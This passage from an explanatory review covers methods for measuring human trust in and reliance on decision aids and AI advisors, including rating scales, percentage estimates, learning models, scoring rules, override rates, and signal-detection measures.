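Averaging several items adds another difficulty, because different sets of ratings can produce the same average. On Jian's seven trust items, for example, one person might rate the aid 3 for "reliable" and "dependable", 4 for "confident" and "trust", and 7 for "familiar", "integrity" and "security". Another might give it 2 for "familiar", 3 for "integrity" and 6 for everything else. Both average 5, but the first person has a low opinion of the aid's reliability and the second has a high one.

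The mixture also affects real scores. McGrath and colleagues gave people written descriptions of AI systems and varied either how well the system performed or its integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Poor performance and low integrity lowered scores on the Jian scale by similarly large amounts. The researchers then made a three-item version with only the statements about confidence in the system, its reliability and whether one can trust it. Low integrity lowered this score too, although none of the three statements mentions integrity. Part of that drop may reflect judgments about accuracy, since an assistant that doesn't serve the user's goals may well give the user worse advice, but a researcher can't tell how much from the score alone.

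Converting trust ratings to percentages by treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100% can give implausible estimates of perceived reliability. One video from Scharowski and colleagues showed a car driving through a city without any failure, and another showed a chatbot correctly answering questions such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. Viewers gave the car an average trust score of 4.1 and the chatbot 4.6, which would convert to 52% and 60%. It seems unlikely that viewers expected the chatbot to get four in ten such questions wrong.

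A questionnaire that uses percentages can still have this problem. Schaefer's questionnaire on trust in robots (2013) has 40 items that begin "What % of the time will this robot", with answers from 0% to 100%. The answer to "have errors" is close to an estimate of accuracy. But other items include "be friendly", "protect people" and "keep classified information secure", so the average over all the items doesn't estimate how often the robot does any one thing.

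### Converting ratings into percentages

A defender of ratings could reply that researchers can estimate the conversion from data. They could ask a group of people for both a rating and a percentage, use regression to find the percentage that typically goes with each rating, and apply the result to studies that collected only ratings. These data are easy to get. Ross's questionnaire on trust in a teammate (2008) already includes both, with several ratings from 1 to 9 and the question "What percentage of responses by Teammate A do you think were correct?"

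The converted ratings can be no more accurate a measure of what people believe than the percentage estimates used for the conversion. If those estimates are good, a researcher planning a new study may as well ask for them directly, so the conversion is mainly useful for old data.

Researchers could avoid percentage estimates by fitting the ratings to the aid's actual accuracy. But this assumes that people's beliefs match the aid's record on average, which is usually what researchers want to test.

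The conversion also gives an average. If half of the people who answer 5 resemble the first operator and half resemble the second, a 5 converts to 75%, which neither operator believes. If both are 80% sure of their own answer, the 75% figure implies that both should override the aid, which is a mistake for the second operator. Converting a 5 into a range, here 55% to 95%, would be more accurate. That range is enough to advise someone who is 97% or 52% sure, but it doesn't help most people in between.

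There is also little reason to expect a conversion from one study to work in another. In the experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, people with the 70% aid started with lower ratings than people with the 50% aid, and as reliability improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose in one group and fell in the other. The researchers also found that trust varied more with the aid's reliability among people who were more confident in their own ability, so the slope relating trust to reliability may differ from person to person. A conversion based on a study of accurate and inaccurate aids would also be wrong if people in the next study rated an aid lower because they disliked its maker.

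Inferring percentages from ratings is most defensible within one person's use of one aid. A researcher could ask for a rating every ten cases and a percentage every fifty, then use each person's own answers to estimate the percentages in between. The cutoffs a person uses to choose between ratings then matter much less, provided they don't change during the session.

### What ratings are good for

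Ratings show change better than they show level. If an operator's answers drop from 6 to 4 over an afternoon, the operator's view of the aid has probably worsened, even though nobody knows what percentage a 6 meant. A single question takes a few seconds, so researchers can ask it 30 times in a session, as Rittenberg and colleagues did, and see when a change began. The three-item version from McGrath and colleagues takes little longer and has been tested more. In separate groups of people, it distinguished good systems from bad ones, as the full scale did.

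Ratings also capture attitudes related to whether people will adopt a system. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, trust scores, age, gender, education, general trust in people and machines, and the quality of the system together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use it. Some of that is probably because people rated trust and intention one after the other on similar scales. People who intend to use a system also may not end up using it. Raees and Papangelis add that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI when they should.

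The broad attitude may matter most, though, to a hospital about to buy diagnostic software. If its radiologists think the software is right on 90% of scans and still rate it 2 out of 7, the hospital needs to find out why before signing the contract. Better accuracy figures may not change the radiologists' minds.

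## Percentage estimates of the aid's accuracy

A percentage estimate is on the scale that Bayes' rule uses, so a researcher can compare it directly with a person's confidence in their own answer. But researchers ask for the percentage in several ways, and one person can sincerely give a different answer to each.

### Four questions about accuracy

An override concerns a single case, so the most relevant question is how likely the aid's *next answer* is to be right. The meaning of the reply depends on when the researcher asks. Before the next customer reaches the door, the doorman can only give an average over the customers who might come. Once he sees the customer, he can allow for a beard or bad light. After the aid has labelled the customer "under 21", his reply no longer reflects the aid alone, but also what he has seen for himself. If he was 78% sure that the customer was over 21 and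 gives the label a likelihood ratio of 4, he should say that the label has a 53% chance of being right. This figure is already the result of the override calculation, so using it as the aid's accuracy would count the doorman's own evidence twice.

Asking what share of an aid's past answers were right partly tests memory. An operator may remember that the aid was right about 80 of 100 ships in clear weather and still expect it to do worse tonight in fog. The estimate also depends on whether the person ever learned the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's estimates of how often an AI advisor had erred tracked its quality only when feedback confirmed the errors. Without feedback, people still rated the unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive, so they had noticed something that their estimates of the error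 rate didn't reflect.

The *number of errors in 100 cases* gives the same information as the percentage correct, since 20 errors in 100 means 80% right. Counts suit the doorman's decision, which calls for separate questions about customers under and over 21. They may also help with very accurate aids, because 1 error in 100 is easy to tell from 5, while 99% and 95% look similar even though the odds of being right are 99 to 1 and 19 to 1.

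Finally, a researcher can ask how often the aid is right *when it gives a particular recommendation*. The answer can differ between "under 21" and "over 21" labels, whereas Kovach and colleagues asked for a single overall figure from 0 to 100%. But as in the example of the doorman's club, the answer also depends on how common the person thinks each state is.

With more than two possible answers, the operator's best choice also depends on which mistakes the aid makes. Suppose an operator has to choose between six types of ship and is 70% sure that a contact is a cargo vessel, with 6% for each of the other types. The aid is right 75% of the time and says "tanker". If its errors are spread evenly, it calls a cargo vessel a tanker 5% of the time. The odds of cargo vessel to tanker are then 0.70 × 0.05 to 0.06 × 0.75, or about 0.8 to 1, and the operator should follow the aid, as the simple comparison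 of 70% with 75% suggests. But if the aid has the same 75% accuracy and calls every cargo vessel it gets wrong a tanker, the 5% becomes 25%, the odds rise to 3.9 to 1, and the operator should override it.

None of these questions measures the person's own accuracy, which the override calculation also requires, but researchers can ask people to estimate it in the same unit. In the face-matching study *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people estimated both their own accuracy and that of a face recognition system. Those who rated the system further above themselves achieved more of their possible improvement when they used it, though the correlation was modest (0.27). The difference between the two estimates correlated much more strongly with people's estimates of their own accuracy (−0.78) than with their estimates of the system's (0.35), so asking only about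 the system would have missed most of the variation in that difference.

### An estimate after every ship

Three experiments with students at the University of Western Australia show in detail how estimates change with experience. One 2022 paper reports the first experiment, and *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports the second and third.

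A student looked at a contact on a maritime display, used a set of rules to classify it as one of six types of vessel, and estimated how likely they were to be right. The aid then recommended a classification, which the student could accept or reject. The next screen showed the correct answer and whether the student and the aid had been right. It also had a slider from 0 to 100, on which the student estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The slider started at 50 every time. The aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so students could not learn to expect more errors on a particular type of vessel.

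The aid's reliability changed during the session in seven of the eight groups:

| Experiment and group | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, high start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| First, low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Second, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Second, high start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Second, low start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
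| Third, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Third, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Third, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

The researchers didn't announce the changes. They told students about the aid's reliability only in the third experiment, where they said it had been right 90% of the time in the past.

After the aid's reliability changed, estimates on average moved towards the new level, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates later, when the aid was performing well again. They also found that students accepted the aid's advice more when they rated it above their own classification. The most recent case also strongly affected estimates, which dropped after a single error.

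People initially underestimated the more accurate aids. In a statistical model fitted to their answers, the average starting belief was 78% for the group whose aid was right 90% of the time and 74% for the group that began with a 95% aid. In the third experiment, the fitted starting beliefs were between 77% and 84%, although the students had been told the aid was right 90% of the time. The group that began with a 55% aid started too high, at about 67%. Some error in both directions is unsurprising, because somebody who has never used an aid has little reason to guess 95% or 55%.

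*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids, and suggests that they expect automation to be perfect and so react strongly when it errs. This could explain steep drops, but it doesn't explain these starting points well, because people who expected perfection would have started near 100%.

### How one case changes the estimate

The *delta rule* is a simple model of learning that gives recent cases more weight. After each case, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened, with a correct answer counting as 100% and an error as 0%:

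new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Take a person with a learning rate of 0.2 who starts at 70%:

1. The aid is right. The outcome is 30 points above the estimate, so the estimate rises by a fifth of that, to 76%.
2. The aid is wrong. The outcome is 76 points below the estimate, which falls by 15.2 points, to 60.8%.
3. The aid is right again. The estimate rises by a fifth of 39.2 points, to 68.6%.

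The person would have ended at 64.6% if the single error had come last and at 71.8% if it had come first, although the aid would have been right in two of the three cases either way. An estimate given after an error is always lower than it would have been after a correct answer by exactly the learning rate, so the last case alone makes a difference of 20 points. A researcher who asks only once, at the end of a session, therefore gets an answer that depends partly on whether the aid happened to be right in the last few cases.

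The estimate also never settles, even if the aid doesn't change. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, an estimate of 80% falls by 16 points after an error and rises by 4 after a correct answer. These changes balance out over many cases, but the estimate keeps varying around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

Someone who gave every past case equal weight would estimate 90% after 36 correct answers in 40, and one more error would lower the estimate only to 88%. The same error would lower the estimate from 90% to 72% for someone who followed the delta rule with a rate of 0.2. Equal weighting gives better estimates for an aid whose accuracy never changes, but the delta rule adapts faster if the software, the weather or the mix of ships changes.

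In 2024, researchers used the data from all three experiments to compare eight models of how people learn an aid's reliability. They fitted each model separately to each of 240 students' answers and scored it on fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The plain delta rule scored well, but no single learning rate could reproduce both the sharp reaction to the latest case and the slow drift over dozens of cases. A low rate made the reaction too weak, and a high rate failed to reproduce the drift.

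The most successful model runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate. When the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, the person reports the fast one. The table shows how this works for a person whose estimate starts at 78%, with learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 31 points. These values are close to the averages for the group whose aid started at 90% accuracy.

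| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 78% | 78% | 0 | 78% |
| After one error | 76% | 51% | 25 | 76% |
| After a second error | 73% | 33% | 40 | 33% |
| After a correct answer | 74% | 56% | 18 | 74% |

The answer falls by 43 points and then rises by 41, although the slow estimate hardly moves. A person with a threshold of 20 points would already have answered 51% after the first error. The slow rate also explains the lag in the averages. At a rate of 0.03, the slow estimate takes about 23 cases to move halfway to a new level, and in the second experiment the level changed every 40 cases.

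The two-speed model fitted best in seven of the eight groups. Another model fitted best in the eighth group, which began with a 55% aid, but only because of one student's unusual answers. Individual students varied much more than these group results suggest. The evidence clearly favored a single model for 83% of students. Among these, the two-speed model was best for 17% to 48%, depending on the group, and a constant estimate with random variation around it was best for 7% to 47%. Others seemed to hold an estimate steady and then revise it in one step.

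The 47% comes from the group whose aid's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70% for 40 ships. A student in that group who said "85%" throughout would have been exactly right about the aid's accuracy over the whole session. But we can't tell from the answers whether such a student thought the drop was too small to matter or had stopped paying attention.

### How much to read into one answer

In the models, each answer is the person's belief plus noise. The standard deviation of the noise averaged between 10 and 21 points in the eight groups, and about 14 in most. With a standard deviation of 14, a student whose belief stayed at 70% would answer between 56% and 84% about two-thirds of the time. Averaging several answers reduces the noise, but if the belief is changing, it also makes that change harder to see, and the researcher may want to see it.

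Noise can also bias the average, because nobody can answer more than 100%. In these models, answers follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 100. If the curve is centered on a belief of 95% and has a standard deviation of 14 points, the average answer is 87%. The implied odds that the aid is correct fall from 19 to 1 to less than 7 to 1. Some of the apparent underestimation of very good aids could come from imprecise use of the slider.

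The slider's starting position can also affect the estimates. If the slider stays at the person's previous answer, repeating that answer takes no effort but revising it slightly does, so beliefs that change gradually can appear to change in jumps. The ship experiments avoided this by returning the slider to 50 before each question. However, this may bias answers towards 50, and anyone who clicks through without thinking records an estimate of 50%.

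The researchers excluded 20 of the original 260 students for giving long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%, or for leaving the slider at 50 more than half the time. The second cutoff is lenient. A student who believed the aid was 80% accurate throughout but skipped one question in five, leaving the slider at 50, would stay in the data with an average of 74%. A slider that shows no marker until the person clicks on the scale would make skipped questions visible and remove 50 as a reference point.

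People may also use the probability scale in a distorted way, for example by avoiding its ends. A common way to model this is to raise the odds a person believes in to some power, then convert the result back into a percentage. With a power of 0.6, a belief of 90% is reported as 79% and a belief of 60% as 56%. The 2024 analysis added a flexible distortion of this kind to the models that allowed it, and the two-speed model still ranked first, followed by the plain delta rule. The conclusion about how people learn therefore doesn't seem to depend on people using the scale perfectly. However, this doesn't show that they used it correctly, and an override calculation requires the estimates to have the right level as well as the right pattern of change.

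Rounding has a similar effect, and it distorts the odds most near the ends of the scale. Rounding 54% to 50% changes the odds that the aid is correct from about 1.2 to 1, while rounding 94% to 90% changes them from almost 16 to 9. An answer of 100%, taken literally, means that the operator should never override the aid, however sure they are. Few people who give that answer can mean this, so a researcher might follow up by asking, for example, how many errors they would expect in 1,000 cases.

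People's estimates of an aid's accuracy can change between rounds even when the aid performs the same, so a changed estimate is not evidence that the aid, or the performance people saw, has changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people three rounds of 30 images in which a system had marked human faces. After each round, people estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage, with instructions not to count. The system was right on 80% of the images in every round, but estimates were lower after the third round than after the first. With another system, which sorted textbook passages by subject and was also right 80% of the time in every round, people thought that it was getting better. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that missed faces are obvious mistakes that gradually lower people's opinion of the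 system, while the text task left more room for interpretation.

### Paying for honest estimates

A person who gains nothing from an accurate estimate may not put much effort into it. Economists therefore often pay people according to a *scoring rule*, a formula that compares the estimate with what happens. The best-known, the quadratic rule, starts from a fixed sum and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the error.

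Suppose the sum is $10 and the question is whether the aid's next answer will be right. A person who reports a probability *p* receives $10 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) if the aid is right and $10 × (1 − *p*²) if it is wrong. The last column shows the average payment for someone who believes the chance is 80%.

| Report | Payment if the aid is right | Payment if the aid is wrong | Average for a belief of 80% |
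|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

An honest report earns the most, whatever the person believes, because a false report lowers the average payment by $10 times the square of the distance between report and belief.

This works only for people who care only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report 70% instead of 80%, which gives up 50 cents if the aid is right and gains $1.50 if it is wrong. For example, if a person's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, the best report for a belief of 80% is about 74%. A researcher would then underestimate how accurate the person thinks the aid is.

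Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a way around this. Their rule pays one of two fixed prizes, and the report affects only the chance of winning the larger one. The numbers in the table can stay the same, with "$9.60" now meaning a 96% chance of $10 and "$3.60" a 36% chance. A person who believes the probability is 80% and reports it has an overall 84% chance of winning, the highest available. Because the only possible payments are $10 and nothing, even a cautious person who prefers $10 to nothing should report honestly. In experiments reported in an earlier version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), people's reports of a known probability were closer to the truth under this rule than under the quadratic one.

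The rule assumes that people can tell which report gives them the best chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. A computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the researchers told the students the probability of red, such as 8 in 10. The students' first task was to report that probability. One group saw how each report would affect their chances of winning $8 and were told that honest reports would maximize those chances. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the working paper that preceded the article, reports that more than 40% of reports in such conditions were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The errors tended towards 50%.

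Students who faced the same rule without seeing the numbers made far fewer false reports, and their errors had no consistent direction, so the task itself wasn't the first group's problem. In a third group, which learned about the payments gradually from feedback, false reports were rare at first but became as common as in the fully informed group. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but false reports remained common.

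The table suggests why. A report of 70% looks attractive to someone who believes 80%, because it lowers the chance of winning the prize by only 5 points in the more likely outcome (from 96% to 91%) and raises it by 15 points in the other (from 36% to 51%). But the first outcome is four times as likely, so reporting 70% reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth only 8 cents with a prize of $8.

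The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants didn't see the payment details, men's estimates of their own rank were more overconfident than women's, which helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original experiment. When participants saw the details, the gap in confidence disappeared. In research on aids, the same pull towards the middle would make people appear to underrate good aids. If an operator is 85% sure of their own answer and believes the aid is right 90% of the time but reports 80%, a researcher would wrongly classify a decision to follow the aid as a mistake.

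Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, found that the results held up across settings and tasks. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in their review *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the most popular payment schemes discourage truthful reports. But they also cite several studies in which unpaid reports did worse than paid ones, so it seems better to keep paying for accuracy and leave out the table of chances than to drop payment altogether. The size of the bias is less certain for beliefs about an aid. The students in Pittsburgh had an exact figure in front of them, while an operator's belief is usually vague and may be easier to influence.

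Paying people for accurate estimates creates another problem when they also earn money for correct decisions. An operator who has followed the aid's advice already gains if the aid is right, and can insure against it being wrong by giving a low estimate, which pays best in that case. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when people have such a stake in the outcome, and add that no scoring rule can solve the problem without full knowledge of how the person values money. Experimenters can largely avoid it by randomly choosing whether to pay for the decision or the estimate, so that nobody can use one payment to insure the other.

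### Whether the question changes the behavior

Asking for an estimate may change how people use the aid. The students in the ship experiments rated their own answer and the aid's next answer on the same scale, up to 160 times. This might have encouraged them to compare the two, which people at work may rarely do. Judging the aid right after learning whether it was correct could also have drawn their attention to its errors.

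The ship experiments can't show whether this happened, because every student answered the question after every ship. Honeycutt and colleagues offer a hint about the effect of paying attention to errors. Some of their participants had to correct the system's mistakes by redrawing the boxes around faces, while others only marked each image as right or wrong. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse. The difference in their percentage estimates was borderline, and correcting a picture takes more work than moving a slider, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the question itself.

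Researchers could easily test directly whether frequent requests for estimates change participants' behavior. They could ask half of the participants for an estimate after every case and the other half only at the end, with the same aid and the same feedback, and compare how often the two groups accept the aid's advice. If the groups behaved alike, frequent questions would be safe to use. If they didn't, researchers would have to choose between tracking how participants' beliefs change and leaving their behavior undisturbed.

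## Agreement and override rates

Researchers can count how often people follow an aid's advice, sometimes from records the work already produces. This shows how people use the aid without researchers having to ask them. But different ways of counting can give very different figures for the same behavior.

### How to calculate the rates

Suppose an operator classifies 1,000 ships as military or civilian. For each ship, the operator enters an answer, sees the aid's answer and then makes a final decision. The operator's initial answers are right 70% of the time, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent:

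| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right at first | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Operator wrong at first | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

There are only two possible answers, so the operator and the aid agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 620 ships. They disagree on the other 380. Suppose the operator switches to the aid's answer on a random 30% of the disagreements and never changes an answer the aid shares. The operator then switches on 114 ships, and 734 final decisions match the aid's advice.

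The *agreement rate* is the share of all final decisions that match the aid's recommendation, here 73%. The *override rate* is the share that go against it, here 27%. The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the aid's answer, here 114 of 380, or 30%. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switching rates.

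Researchers need to say which cases they counted. If they count overrides only among the initial disagreements, this operator's override rate is 70% instead of 27%. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) scores advice acceptance as 1 if a person changes their initial choice to the AI's option and 0 otherwise. The operator's rate would be 11% if this formula were applied to all 1,000 ships, because every ship on which the operator already agreed with the aid would also score 0.

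For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far a person moves towards the aid's number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a doorman guesses that a customer is 20, the aid says 28 and the doorman settles on 22, he has moved 2 of the 8 years toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close. The weight also depends on how accurate people think their own guesses are. Someone who thinks the aid's guesses and their own are equally accurate, with independent errors, should go halfway, whether they think both are excellent or both are poor.

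### What an initial answer adds

A researcher needs the operator's initial answers to know that the aid changed only 114 of the 734 decisions that matched it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) relates this kind of measurement to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do. Participants gave an initial answer in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Researchers can also ask how sure people are of their initial answer, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* does with a scale from 0 to 100.

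However, asking for an initial answer may change how people use the advice. They have to think about the case before seeing the aid's recommendation, and they may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

People hold on to their initial answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In the same cases, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's advice gave the AI's answer 71% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, because the first person had already interpreted the evidence as favoring a different answer, while the second was judging it for the first time.

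Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of the initial answer more directly. People predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction along with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. But Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the best score people could have achieved with the available information differed between the groups. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't establish that both groups used the advice equally well.

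Researchers who don't want to ask for an initial answer could have people judge some cases alone, run the aid on the same cases without showing its output, and count how often the two agree. This gives the level of agreement to expect when the aid has no influence, but it can't show which decisions the aid changed.

### Why agreement is not a belief

An operator's agreement rate depends partly on the operator's own accuracy, so a rate of 73% does not show that the operator thinks the aid is right about 73% of the time. An operator with the same skill who never looked at the aid would still agree with it on 62% of the ships. A veteran who is right 90% of the time and ignores the aid would agree with it on 74%, because out of 1,000 ships both would get 720 right and 20 wrong. That is slightly higher than the rate for the first operator, who adopts the aid's answer in three out of ten disagreements.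 Agreement is higher still if the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

The ten datasets show a similar pattern. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. Going by Berger and colleagues' figures, people switched to the AI's answer in about 29% of these cases. Their final decisions would then match the AI's advice about three-quarters of the time, although the advice changed only about one decision in ten.

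The switching rate leaves out the cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, but it still depends on the person's own skill. When the aid disagrees with the operator, it is right on 240 of 380 ships, or 63%. When it disagrees with the veteran, it is right on 80 of 260, or 31%. Based on these averages, the operator should switch 100% of the time and the veteran 0%, even if both know that the aid is right 80% of the time.

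Switching can also depend on other aids. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI models. When the models disagreed with each other, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of the models was right. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct initial answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found that people in a simulation used a perfectly reliable drone less when they were also monitoring an unreliable one. A researcher who had only the reliable drone's record might attribute the lower use to that drone's performance.

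### Matching and maximizing

Suppose there are two possible answers and both mistakes are equally bad. A person who can't see the ship at all, and correctly believes that the aid is right 80% of the time, should always follow it and will be right on 80% of ships. Following the aid on a random 80% of ships makes the person right on only 68%, because they accept 80% of its correct answers and reject 20% of its wrong ones (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

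Many people nevertheless do something like this, which psychologists call *probability matching*. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on other tasks while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched how often they responded to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none. Matching is less clearly a mistake here than with the ships, because responding interrupts other work, and a student might sensibly ignore an alarm at a busy moment and respond to the next one.

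One possible reason for matching is that people look for patterns in random sequences. Someone who thinks they can tell when the aid is due for an error will sometimes go against it, even if its errors are unpredictable.

If everyone matched and had no evidence of their own, a researcher could read their beliefs directly from their agreement rates. But people who make the best choice every time follow the aid on every ship, whether they think it is right 55% or 95% of the time, so their 100% agreement shows only that they put its accuracy above 50%. A belief of 80% could therefore produce an agreement rate of 80% or 100%, depending on the strategy, which the researcher may not know.

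The same limitation applies to people who have their own evidence. The doorman's override, for example, set only an upper bound on the label's likelihood ratio. To narrow the range of possible ratios, researchers need choices made at many levels of confidence and a model of how people choose.

### Alerts and silence

Many aids give an alert when they detect a problem and otherwise stay silent. For such aids, researchers often calculate two rates. *Compliance* is the share of alerts on which the person acts, and *reliance*, in this narrow sense, is the share of silent cases in which the person takes no action. Patton calculates both rates regardless of whether the aid was right.

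Suppose two monitors each watch 200 patients, half of whom need help:

| | Monitor with more false alarms | Monitor with more misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 30 | 10 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| Alerts that are right | 90 of 120 (75%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Silences that are right | 70 of 80 (88%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Right overall | 80% | 80% |

Both monitors are right 80% of the time, but a nurse has more reason to act on an alert from the second and more reason to stay put when the first is silent. False alarms should therefore mainly lower compliance, and misses mainly reliance. In experiments with simulated drones published in 2006, operators handled system failures worse when the aid meant to detect them was prone to false alarms. When the aid was prone to misses, they did worse on their other tasks, probably because people who can't rely on silence have to keep checking the instruments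 themselves.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested 68 people on a simulated task of preventing drone collisions. They made false alarms and misses equally noticeable, because the greater attention false alarms attract might have caused the differences found earlier. Compliance was higher with an aid that tended to miss collisions, and reliance was higher with an aid that tended to give false alarms. Trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both. A single trust rating, or a single agreement rate for all cases, would have concealed the difference in behavior.

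### The shift in the person's criterion

A nurse who responds to 90% of alerts may be following the monitor, or may have noticed that most of those patients looked ill. Researchers can separate the two by comparing these responses with what the nurse does without a monitor.

*Signal detection theory* provides a way to do this. It assumes that each case gives a person some amount of evidence, and that the person reports a target when the evidence exceeds a cutoff, or *criterion*. Someone with a low criterion needs little evidence, so they find more targets but also give more false alarms. The usual formula is

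criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The hit rate is how often the person reports a target when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report one when there isn't. The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Here is a hypothetical person looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage:

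| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| After the aid says "weapon" | 90% | 60% | −0.77 |
| After the aid says "no weapon" | 40% | 10% | 0.77 |

The criterion falls by 0.77 when the aid indicates a weapon and rises by 0.77 when it indicates no weapon. The fall measures compliance, and the rise measures reliance. The difference between the two z values measures how well the person can tell whether a weapon is present. It is about 1 in all three rows, so the aid changed how much evidence the person requires but not how well they read the X-ray.

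An experiment published in 2014 used this measure with 60 students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. In some blocks, a red "target" cue or a green "no target" cue appeared before each image, and the students learned after every answer whether they were right. For two of the four groups, the "no target" cue was right 90% of the time, while the "target" cue was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. For the remaining two groups, the "target" cue was right 90% of the time, and the "no target" cue was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other.

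Although the "no target" cue was equally accurate for the first two groups, the group with the 95% "target" cue relied on it, while the group with the 75% "target" cue showed no reliable shift in criterion. False alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance. Changing the accuracy of the "no target" cue had no detectable effect on compliance, but with so few students in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

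In this experiment both cues were visible and the students received feedback on every image, which counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that false alarms were more noticeable. They suggested that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any fault in the aid makes them more careful. If so, the students' weak reliance on the "no target" cue would not mean that they thought it was usually wrong.

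The criterion shift also requires many cases, because the researcher has to calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for each cue. It can't be calculated directly for people who always follow the aid. Their rates are 100% or 0%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rates first.

### Scoring reliance against the right answer

Measures of *appropriate reliance* score people on whether they follow an aid when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The simplest ones use only the final decision. The operator with the 1,000 ships followed the aid on 102 of the 200 ships it got wrong. But on 60 of those 102, the operator had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so the advice did not change the decision.

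Schemmer and colleagues introduced two rates in 2023 that avoid this problem by leaving out cases where the person and the aid agreed at first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the aid was right. The operator did this in 72 of 240 cases, or 30%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the aid was wrong. The operator did this in 98 of 140 cases, or 70%.

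The two rates add up to 100% because the operator gave in at random. A total above 100% means the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. In the datasets from Berger and colleagues, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and kept their own right answers 80% of the time, for a total of 114%.

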